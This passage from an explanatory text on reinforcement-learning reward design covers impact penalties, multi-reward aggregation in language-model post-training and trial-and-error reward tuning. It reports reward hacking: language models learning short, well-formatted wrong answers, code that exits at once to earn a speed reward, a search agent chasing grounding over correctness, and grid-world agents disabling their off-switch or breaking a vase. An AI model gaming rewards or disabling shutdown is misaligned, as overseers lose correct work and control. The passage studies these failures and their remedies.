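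Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, get round this by measuring what the agent can still bring about. At each step, the agent receives

r − β·d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent is now in, s′ is the *baseline* state used for comparison, d measures how far the two differ, and β is the weight of the penalty. The weight should be large enough to stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a second, but small enough to let it break eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

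Their measure starts from the *reachability* R(x; y) of state y from state x. If the agent can get from x to y in n steps at best, the reachability is γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor, and if it can't get there at all, the reachability is 0. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states z:

d(s; s′) = average over z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

In the office example with γ set to 1, a state counts as 1 if the robot can ever reach it and 0 if it can't. If the vase is whole in half of all possible states, breaking it puts that half out of reach and makes d 0.5. Driving across the floor incurs no penalty, because the robot can drive back. Breaking the vase on the third step gained the robot 0.66, and the penalty at that point is worth 0.81 × 0.5β, so any β above about 1.62 protects the vase without the designer having to mention vases.

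A simpler measure would depend only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline state. The penalty for breaking one vase would then be the same as for breaking a hundred, so once the robot had broken one, breaking more would add no penalty. Relative reachability is better but doesn't entirely solve this problem. In an office with ten vases, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach. Breaking the second puts another quarter out of reach, and the penalty for the tenth is about a thousandth of β. If β is only just large enough to protect the first vase, it won't protect the second. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might help, but they leave this to future work.

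### Undoing a rescue

The choice of baseline causes more problems than the choice of measure. Amodei and colleagues considered two baselines, the starting state and the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. A third, the *stepwise inaction* baseline, is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in tiny grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry diner while the agent walks to a goal. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off and breaks. In the third, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the quickest route pushes the box irreversibly into a corner. The table gives results for relative reachability with a discount factor of 0.99. The scores in brackets run from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for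 the best.

| Wanted behaviour | No penalty | Starting state | Agent never acted | Agent skipped latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | Mostly (0.8) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Save the vase and leave it off the belt | Yes (0.98) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keep the box out of the corner | No (0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating it would have made the starting state unreachable. With the second baseline, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so every further step with an intact vase counted as a deviation. The stepwise baseline avoids this because the agent is penalized only once for each action.

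In the sushi and vase tests, an agent without any penalty behaved well, and adding a penalty with the wrong baseline made it behave worse. Krakovna and colleagues designed the worlds to bring out such faults, so the results don't show how often they would occur elsewhere. For each penalty, they also tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. This tuning helped the penalties succeed, but a designer who could fully measure those preferences would hardly need a penalty.

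The stepwise baseline can also miss side effects. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a deviation from that crash, so the agent gets no penalty for it.

### Keeping other goals within reach

The stepwise baseline comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who proposed a related penalty called *attainable utility preservation*. Instead of counting states, it uses a set of sample goals, each with its own reward function, and asks how much an action changes the return the agent could get on each of them. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return available on sample goal i after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is

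the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent divides this by the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts the product from the task reward. Breaking expensive equipment would interfere with many goals, probably including the one the designer really wanted. The sample goals therefore don't have to include that one, and Turner and colleagues generated them at random. They normally used 30 but found that five were enough.

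The new penalty was tested in five grid worlds. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch, but it passed the other two tests, which resembled the ones with the sushi and the vase. An agent with the full version of the penalty passed all five. The original form of relative reachability, which uses a baseline in which the agent never acts, failed the off-switch and vase tests.

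The formula uses an absolute value to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can do more for nearly every goal if it disables the switch, so a penalty only on losses would allow this. The absolute value penalizes gains as well. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements people would welcome.

If the penalty's weight, λ, is too large, the agent has the same problem as the parked robot. In these tests, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing on any sample goal. This makes the penalty equal to the sum it is divided by, so the weighted penalty is λ and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues found that the agent never finished its task at those weights.

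More recent work has kept the general form and changed the parts:

- *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes, the choice with which Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its off-switch.
- *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the rate of harm compared with a reference action, which could be an existing policy's choice instead of doing nothing.
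- Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that the 2019 method has no principled way to choose λ. Their version for language-model agents raises the weight after a harmful action and lowers it after safe ones.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that these penalties protect the agent's own options. A robot that parks in front of somebody's office door loses almost nothing, because it can drive away again, but the person inside can't get out.

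### Eight terms and a safety margin

For all these hazards, a reward with many terms can work well, and Hao's robot arm is a good recent example, though only in simulation. The arm had to get past two pillars that drifted about, and it couldn't observe their positions or thickness. Its reward had eight terms:

| Reward term | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Charge at each step for the remaining distance | Moving towards the target |
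| One-off bonus for arriving | Making detours worth their cost |
| Reward for each reduction in distance | Progress |
| Penalty for sudden changes in commanded speed | Smooth motion |
| Penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar | A safety margin |
| Penalty for rising above the pillars | Going round instead of over |
| Penalty for a collision | No contact |
| Cost per step | Short routes |

The reward for progress has the same fault as the bicycle's shaping reward, since the arm can earn it repeatedly by moving back and forth, but here the distance penalty and the step penalty both discourage this. The smoothness penalty applies only to changes in speed, so the arm can steer around a pillar without incurring it.

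Hao compared arms trained with and without the proximity penalty. Without it, passing a pillar at one millimetre earns the same reward as passing at ten centimetres, and the longer way round takes extra steps, so the arm learned to pass within 9.6 mm of the pillars. That was enough clearance for the training pillars, which had a radius of only 3 cm, so the fault in the reward stayed hidden during training. When the radius was 5.5 cm, the arm reached the target without a collision in fewer than 10% of attempts.

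With the proximity penalty, the arm kept 47.9 mm away and succeeded in more than 88% of attempts at every radius tested, though its route was about 19% longer. The result held for three learning algorithms. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger, instead of adding a proximity penalty, produced a safety margin in only one or two training runs out of ten.

This result fits poorly with the advice to reward only what the agent should achieve and not how. The reward already penalised collisions, which were the outcome that mattered, but the arm also needed a rule about how to move. The rule has limits, because the arm learns a fixed route and can't detect when a pillar is thicker. Adding 25 mm to a pillar's radius uses up more than half of the margin, and Hao didn't test larger increases.

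## Combining several terms into one number

Hao's robot arm had eight reward terms, but at each step its learning algorithm received only their total. The rule that turns several terms into one number is the *aggregation*, and designers usually choose a weighted sum. A sum loses information, because the same total can come from very different terms. Suppose a language model answers a maths question and earns 1 for being correct, 1 for using the required format and 1 for being short:

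| Answer | Correct | Format | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, badly formatted, long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, well formatted, long | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, well formatted, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct, well formatted, short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With these equal weights, a correct but badly formatted answer scores the same as a wrong but well-formatted one, and a short, well-formatted wrong answer scores higher than both. The ideal answer still scores highest, so a designer who checked only which behaviour scores best would approve the reward, as with the large survival bonus for walking robots.

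Most of the recent evidence on combining reward terms comes from *post-training*, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text, when rewards shape its behaviour. Designers often combine a *primary* reward for the task, such as correctness, with *auxiliary* rewards for other properties, such as brevity.

### How GRPO compares answers

A common post-training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. GRPO then calculates an *advantage* for each one:

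advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose one answer out of eight is correct but long, five are wrong but short, and two are wrong and long. If correctness and brevity each add 1 to the reward, the correct answer and the five short ones all total 1 and get the same advantage, 0.58. Five answers then reinforce guessing and only one reinforces working the problem out, so the next group will probably contain even more short guesses.

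### Accuracy falls while the total rises

Yuan, Fan and colleagues observed this kind of takeover in a 2026 preprint, *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models on 10,000 maths problems with GRPO and equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together (the total minus accuracy) rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which anyone who logged only the total would have mistaken for progress.

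Recovery is hard at that point. Few groups still contain a correct answer, so GRPO has few chances to reinforce one.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to change the weights during training. A term gets more weight if its average score is behind the others, if its score varies a lot from answer to answer, or if it has stopped improving. The calculation multiplies three factors, one for each signal. The factor for lagging behind is

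S = ln(1 + e^(5 × (average of all terms − average of this term)))

If format and length scored equally, the step-40 averages give an S of 2.90 for accuracy and 0.22 each for format and length. If we leave out the other signals and scale the weights to add up to 3, accuracy gets a weight of 2.6, and format and length get 0.2 each. A tidy wrong answer then scores 0.4, and an untidy correct one scores 2.6.

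The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with four billion parameters, are averages over three sets of maths problems, in per cent:

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights, accuracy counting double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

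With fixed equal weights, training made the model worse at maths. Doubling the relative weight of accuracy helped, but not enough. At that ratio, a short, well-formatted wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one that is long and badly formatted.

Adaptive weights raised accuracy but lowered format and length compliance by about 25 points. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long reasoning, and an answer that reaches the limit of 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before closing its required tags scores badly on both format and length. If all three measures matter equally, the fixed weights are better, with an average of 75 against 67. The adaptive weights are better only for people who care much more about accuracy, which presumably includes most people who want a maths problem solved.

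Yuan and colleagues also tested an older method that gives more weight to whichever term has improved most recently. It reached 51.2% accuracy, with format and length both above 95%, beating the fixed weights on all three measures. The fixed-weight model had got stuck on a behaviour that scored lower under its own reward than another behaviour that training could reach.

The damage depends on the model, the algorithm and the reward terms. DeepSeek-Math-7B started at 8.5% accuracy and improved to 15.9% with fixed weights and 18.6% with adaptive ones, with format and length at about 97% in both cases. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second, learned model to evaluate answers, fixed weights left accuracy at 54.3%, close to where it began. In open-ended writing, where scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rise together, adaptive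 weights gained only about half a point.

The experiments show that adaptive weights beat fixed ones on accuracy, but without a model trained on accuracy alone for comparison, they don't show whether the format and length terms were worth including.

### Why the easier term wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, also a preprint, did include models trained on correctness alone, and they offer a theory of why sums fail. Their theory covers a single question, a primary reward and an auxiliary reward, each of which is either 0 or 1. The model chooses between three actions:

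- The auxiliary-favouring action, such as a short guess, always earns the auxiliary reward. It earns the primary reward as well with probability η, the *compatibility* of the two rewards.
- The primary-favouring action, such as working the problem out, earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, the *primary success rate*, and nothing if it fails.
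- A useless action earns nothing.

With a compatibility of 0.1 and a primary success rate of 0.9, the expected rewards are:

| Action | Primary | Auxiliary | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary-favouring | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Primary-favouring | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

The action that is right 91% of the time has a lower total reward than the one that is right 10% of the time, because aiming for correctness sometimes fails and aiming for brevity never does. The totals differ by (1 − η)(1 − ρ), here 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the action that favours brevity, the auxiliary term, has the higher total whenever the probabilities η and ρ are both below 1.

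Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then keeps raising the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action towards 1, even if the model starts out strongly preferring the other action. The theorem covers any *symmetric* aggregation, meaning one whose total stays the same when the two rewards are swapped. It also requires that satisfying one reward earns more than satisfying neither, and that satisfying both earns at least as much as satisfying one.

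The proof relies on strong assumptions. It replaces the random sampling of answers with its average effect and describes where training ends up after unlimited time. It also assumes that an agent that pursues the auxiliary reward is certain to get it. If the primary reward were equally certain, training would settle on whichever of the two actions was more likely at the start.

The model can take a long time to settle on the auxiliary-favouring action. In a calculation with the numbers above, it initially chose the primary-favouring action 45% of the time, the auxiliary-favouring one 5% and the useless one 50%. The designer's true objective, which gave correctness nine times the value of brevity, improved at first as the model chose the useless action less often, so a designer who stopped training early would have recorded a success. The auxiliary-favouring action then slowly replaced the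 primary-favouring one, passing 99% after about 10,000 updates.

Li and colleagues saw something similar in a real training run. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, with an auxiliary reward for giving a negative number as the final answer. They chose this as an example of a faulty reward, since only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. For most of the run, the model was about as accurate as one trained on correctness alone, but by the end its accuracy had dropped to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the other model.

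Whether the outcome counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. If the designer valued a short guess as much as a correct solution, choosing the guess would be the right policy.

### How large the weight must be

A designer who values correctness more can give it more weight. With weights w_P for the primary reward and w_A for the auxiliary one, the expected totals are

auxiliary-favouring: ηw_P + w_A

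primary-favouring: (η + (1 − η)ρ)w_P + ηw_A

Subtracting the first total from the second leaves (1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A). This is positive when

w_P > w_A / ρ

The compatibility drops out, and only the success rate matters:

| Primary success rate ρ | Primary weight needed if the auxiliary weight is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | more than 1.11 |
| 0.5 | more than 2 |
| 0.1 | more than 10 |
| 0.01 | more than 100 |

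Harder tasks therefore need larger ratios. A training set usually mixes easy and hard questions, and the same weight applies to all of them, so the ratio must be large enough for the hardest question that matters to the designer. At 100 to 1, a short correct answer earns only 1% more than a long correct one.

This rule is exact for algorithms that follow expected reward, including Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In ordinary GRPO, the division can cancel the weight. If no answer in a group is correct, the only rewards are 0 and w_A. Reducing w_A then shrinks the differences between rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so an auxiliary weight of 0.001 has the same effect on that group as a weight of 1.

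Such groups are common in hard tasks. Before training, the smaller model Qwen3-1.7B failed all four attempts on 86% of the test problems. Li and colleagues calculated how GRPO behaves when the rewards are incompatible and the model initially favours the auxiliary action. At primary success rates of 0.45 and below, the model still ended up favouring the auxiliary action even when the auxiliary reward had a thousandth of the primary reward's weight. At success rates of 0.75 and above, it switched to the primary action whenever the primary reward had the larger weight, which is a more lenient condition than the rule.

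Li and colleagues gave the reward for negative answers five different weights between 0.1 and 0.5. At every weight, Qwen3-1.7B ended up giving negative answers almost all the time, and its accuracy was 2–3%, compared with 31% when it was trained on correctness alone. Lower weights only delayed this. But Qwen3-4B was almost unaffected with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, so testing those weights on the larger model would not have revealed the problem in the smaller one.

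### Normalising each term separately

Another option is to apply GRPO's formula to each term separately and add the results. This *per-term normalisation* stops a term with widely spread rewards from dominating the others, and it gives a rare success extra credit. The table below shows the advantages for two groups of eight answers. The mixed group is the earlier one, with one correct long answer, five wrong short ones and two wrong long ones. The hard group has eight wrong answers, five of them short.

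| Aggregation | Mixed group: correct, long | Mixed group: wrong, short | Mixed group: wrong, long | Hard group: wrong, short | Hard group: wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.61 | −0.27 | −0.63 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| Per-term normalisation | 1.35 | 0.40 | −1.67 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| Brevity earns reward only if correct | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |

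In the mixed group, per-term normalisation gives the correct answer more than three times the advantage of a short guess, though there are five short guesses. In the hard group, it makes no difference because the correctness term is the same for every answer, so only brevity affects the result.

The evidence on per-term normalisation is mixed but mostly discouraging. When Li and colleagues added a reward for answers under 200 tokens, both Qwen models they tested with per-term normalisation collapsed into bare guesses, as they did with a plain sum. Yuan and colleagues tested GDPO, a version that normalises again after adding the terms. With fixed equal weights, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 37.5% to 52.5%, still below the 55.9% from before training. Adding adaptive weights brought it to 57.2%.

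Adaptive weights increase the weight of whichever reward term is lagging, even if that term is faulty. Yuan and colleagues' experiments couldn't reveal this weakness because all their terms were reasonable. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers 0.7% of the time and correct ones 6.8% of the time. At those rates, Yuan and colleagues' formula would give the faulty reward for negative answers more than three times the weight of the correctness reward. Neither team reports trying this, but Yuan and colleagues do warn that their method balances rewards without checking whether they are valid.

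### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

The last row of the table shows *gating*, the remedy Li and colleagues propose. The auxiliary reward counts only if the answer has also earned the primary one:

R = P(1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

Here P and A are the primary and auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how much the auxiliary one matters. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. In the two-action example, the auxiliary-favouring action now has an expected reward of 0.10 and the primary-favouring one has 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that, under the same idealised conditions as before, GRPO settles on the primary-favouring action whenever λ and the primary success rate are both above zero.

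The main results for Qwen3-4B used the reward for answers under 200 tokens. The score is *pass@4*, the share of problems where at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Qwen3-4B | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 0.220 | 9 |
| Brevity gated by correctness | 0.581 | 175 |

The model trained on the sum of the reward terms wrote only a number. It still beat the untrained model, probably because many of the untrained model's answers were cut off at the 512-token limit. With gating, answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone, and pass@4 was about five points lower.

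Gating also worked for program-writing. When a reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds was added to the reward for correctness, the smaller Qwen model learned to write programs that exit at once, and none of them solved a test problem. No correct program could finish that fast. With gating, the model solved as many problems as one trained on correctness alone.

A rule that looks stricter, rewarding only answers that satisfy both terms, did badly. A model that can't yet solve problems briefly gets no reward for solving them at length, so the easiest way for it to get a reward is to guess correctly. With the brevity reward, both Qwen models ended up writing nine-token answers. A constraint on the share of short answers led to the same result.

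Although gating limited the brevity reward to correct answers, 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers at λ = 1 were short and wrong, and only 16% were short and correct. A model can't predict which of its short attempts will succeed, so rewarding the successful ones may also encourage short failures.

Gating reduced accuracy more on two of Meta's Llama models. With a brevity reward for answers under 128 tokens, their accuracies were 66% and 63%, compared with 77% when the reward was for correctness alone. With the plain sum, the smaller model gave bare guesses and its accuracy was below 30%, while the larger model still reached between 55% and 62%. These brevity targets were severe. When Qwen3-4B was trained on correctness alone, only about a fifth of its answers were under 200 tokens, so the experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of a mild preference for shorter answers.

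Low accuracy can also hide a collapse. On problems that were very hard for it, a small Llama model trained on the summed reward gave answers of about eight tokens, but it was still 17% accurate, compared with 20% when trained on correctness alone. This might be why DeepSeek-Math-7B, which started at only 8.5% accuracy, seemed to do well with fixed weights in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

### Choosing the primary term

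Gating requires someone to decide which term is primary. The designer often knows, but Li and colleagues also propose a test. They train a copy of the model on each term alone for 300 steps, then use each copy's answers to measure how much it differs from the original model. Their measure is the *reverse KL divergence* per token, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. The term that changes the model least becomes primary.

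The reasoning is that shortcuts tend to be behavior that the untrained model rarely produces. For example, an untrained model almost never answers every question with the same negative number, so a copy that has learned to do this has moved a long way from the original. In the tests on the two smaller Qwen models, training on the auxiliary reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far from the original as training on correctness did, so the method always selected correctness.

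Li and colleagues report no run with the wrong term as primary, but the formula shows what to expect. If brevity is primary and λ is 1, a long correct answer earns 0, a short wrong one earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. In the two-action example, the expected rewards become 0.55 for guessing and 0.10 for working the problem out. The gate would then favor guessing, and the gap between the two expected rewards would be much wider than with a plain sum.

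The test could plausibly make this mistake because it favours whatever the model already does. A term for polite wording, for example, might barely change a model that is already polite. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee agreement with what the designer wants, and that their method assumes at least one of the terms has no rare shortcut. A designer who knows that correctness matters most should probably specify that directly and skip the test.

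### Five terms for a search agent

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book-length preprint by a practitioner, describes a similar failure outside controlled experiments. Verma trained a model with four billion parameters to answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia text. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measured |
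|---|---|
| Correctness | Overlap between the answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1 |
| Grounding | Whether the words of the answer appeared in the retrieved text |
| Cost penalty | Number of searches |
| Redundancy penalty | Repeated or very similar searches |
| Format penalty | Malformed search commands |

Each added term addressed a fault Verma had seen or expected, such as answering from memory or searching too much. But the agent could earn the grounding reward and avoid all three penalties without answering correctly. At step 500, it answered 26.8% of test questions exactly. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but exact answers had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the agent's outputs became extremely long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again by step 1,416.

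Verma concluded that the fault lay in the structure of the sum and that new weights would only move it elsewhere. The replacement was a smooth gate:

R = F + F·σ(F)·B

F is the correctness score, B is the total of the other four terms, and σ(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). The multiplier F·σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one. Partly correct answers therefore get some credit for good searching, whereas an all-or-nothing gate would give them none. Verma warns that gating can't help an agent that is almost never right, because the added terms then have no effect.

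The formula gates penalties along with rewards. Twenty searches therefore don't lower the score of a completely wrong answer, because the multiplier cancels the cost penalty. If the penalties on a perfect answer add up to more than about 1.37, its total falls below zero, and it scores lower than a completely wrong answer. A designer who gates penalties still has to limit their weights.

Verma also found the added terms useful. An agent trained on correctness alone searched far too often and then collapsed, although the same approach worked well for Li and colleagues' models. One difference is that Verma's agent had to act over several steps, where waste and malformed commands can ruin an attempt before it reaches an answer. In the same comparisons, Verma's agent with the ungated sum "survives but worse", a milder result than the collapse at step 1,302.

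The measurements are also unreliable. Two evaluations of Verma's best agent, each with 500 questions per test set, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma couldn't explain the difference. This difference is larger than the drop from 26.8% to 19.9% that first revealed the problem.

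## Tuning the reward by trial and error

Verma arrived at the search agent's reward by running the agent, looking for faults and changing the terms. Most designers likewise write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, change a weight or add a term, and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had recently designed a reward. Of these, 22 had used trial and error, and seven had changed a reward to close a loophole that their agent had found. Trial and error is also the usual method among driving researchers.

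The loop lets a designer see what the agent does, which is hard to predict from a formula. But each trial tests the reward together with one *training setup*, meaning the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment. If the agent does well, the reward may be sound, or it may only suit that setup. For example, the corridor hint that failed at a discount factor of 0.99 would have passed every trial at 0.9.

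### Overfitting a reward to a training setup

In other kinds of machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples closely at the expense of new ones. Booth and colleagues carry the idea over to rewards. A reward r₁ is *overfit* to a training setup D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where M is the expected task metric of the agents trained with a reward, and D is a wider range of setups. In words, r₁ beats r₂ in the setup where the designer tried them and loses to it across the wider range. An overfit reward can still describe the task correctly. An agent that maximised it would do the job, but many learning algorithms may never get that far.

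To find out how common this is, they used *Hungry Thirsty*, a small grid world with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

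The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers describe it, in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues tried nine values between −1 and 1 for each number, left out some combinations that obviously favoured drinking over eating, and trained ten agents with each of the remaining 5,196 rewards. They then ranked the rewards by how much the agents had eaten during training, and repeated the experiment with other settings.

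The rankings were almost unrelated. Rank correlations between discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 were 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. At a correlation of 0.12, two settings rank a pair of rewards in the same order roughly 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

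For example, agents trained with [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] spent about 47 steps per episode fed at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 6 at 0.99. These are averages over 1,000 further runs, so the difference isn't due to chance. The low correlations are harder to interpret, because ten runs per reward leave some noise in the rankings, which pulls the correlations towards zero. The scores also cover the whole of training, so a reward that leads slowly to excellent behaviour ranks below one that leads quickly to mediocre behaviour.

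One reward, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], did work well across discount factors. It came first at 0.99, and in the longer reruns it also matched or beat the original winners at 0.8 and 0.5. It is effectively the task metric, with a small penalty for each hungry step and no reward for drinking. But when the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25, its score fell from about 49 fed steps per episode to 27, while another reward reached 38.

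How well a reward works also depends on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues compared 107 hand-written rewards using Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates, and three algorithms based on neural networks: PPO, A2C and DDQN. The correlation between how well the rewards worked under one algorithm and under another was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric.

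The most striking case was the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. Agents trained with DDQN were fed on about 46 steps per episode, while those trained with A2C were fed about once in 47 episodes. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward because its results differed so much, so a smaller gap was to be expected in further runs. In 30 more runs, the agents were fed on about 28 steps per episode with DDQN and 3 with A2C, so the reward still worked with the first algorithm and failed with the second.

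Tuning the reward by trial and error also makes research on algorithms harder to judge. Suppose a team tunes a reward until its new algorithm works, then removes one part of the algorithm and finds that the agent does worse. The part may be valuable, or the team may have tuned the reward to suit it. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that serves as a setting to help the algorithm learn. The team can then adjust the learning reward for each algorithm and compare the agents on the task reward.

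### Thirty people and a grid

Booth and colleagues also gave the task to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They had to train at least three agents and submit their best combination. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent came in the top ten.

Although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone, 97% of participants shaped the reward. On average, participants tried about four different rewards. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto advise against shaping, but add an exploration bonus to a reward in their own textbook.

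Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Booth and colleagues count a participant as having overfitted if a reward they discarded did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, the discarded reward led to about 28 fed steps per episode, and the submitted one led to about one every five episodes.

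That test is rather strict on the participants, since each discarded reward has three chances to beat the one they chose. When Booth and colleagues instead compared averages over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 people (46%) had overfitted.

A more serious problem is that many of the rewards did not encode the task, even though it fits on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid. Booth and colleagues tested this by calculating the best policy for each submitted reward and counting how often the agent ate under it, so that the learning algorithm did not affect the result. The best policy was correct for 83% of the rewards when food and water were close together, but for only 47% when they were as far apart as possible.

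### A reward that works only when food is near

The reward that participant P23 chose, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], shows how the distance between food and water matters. In the 4 × 4 grid, they are 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest.

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step. Alternatively, it can walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty and walk back. If we leave out discounting and assume that one step of drinking always works, a trip without mishaps earns:

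| Stage of the trip | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walking there, hungry but not thirsty | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Eating for 10 steps on average, thirsty after the last | 9 × 1 + 0.5 = 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 3 × −0.05 = −0.15 | 9 × −0.05 = −0.45 |
| Drinking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 11.35 in 17 steps | 14.05 in 29 steps |
| Average per step | 0.67 | 0.48 |

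When food is 9 steps away, even a successful trip earns less reward per step than staying at the water. Many trips also fail because the agent gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back unfed. It reaches the food 73% of the time when the food is 3 steps away, but only 39% of the time when it is 9 steps away. Counting failed trips, the average reward per step is 0.62 at 3 steps and 0.39 at 9. The best policy is therefore to fetch food when it is near and stay at the water when it is far. In the second case the agent never eats, although making the trips would have fed it on about 45 steps out of 200.

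The problem comes from the reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. If the other three values stay the same, going for food beats standing at the water as long as this one is below about 0.66 in the easy layout and 0.32 in the hard one. P23's value is therefore low enough for the easy layout but too high for the hard one. As with the weight on the coffee robot's jerkiness, the limits can't be found by looking at the reward alone.

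A trial in an easy layout can't reveal the fault because the reward is correct in that layout. The software picked a new layout for each agent and kept it throughout that agent's training. Only 4 of the 12 possible layouts put food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained the minimum of three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing one of those four. Those who did see one could easily have blamed the layout for a poor score, since even a perfect agent eats less than half as often there as in an easy one.

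### Judging states instead of adding up rewards

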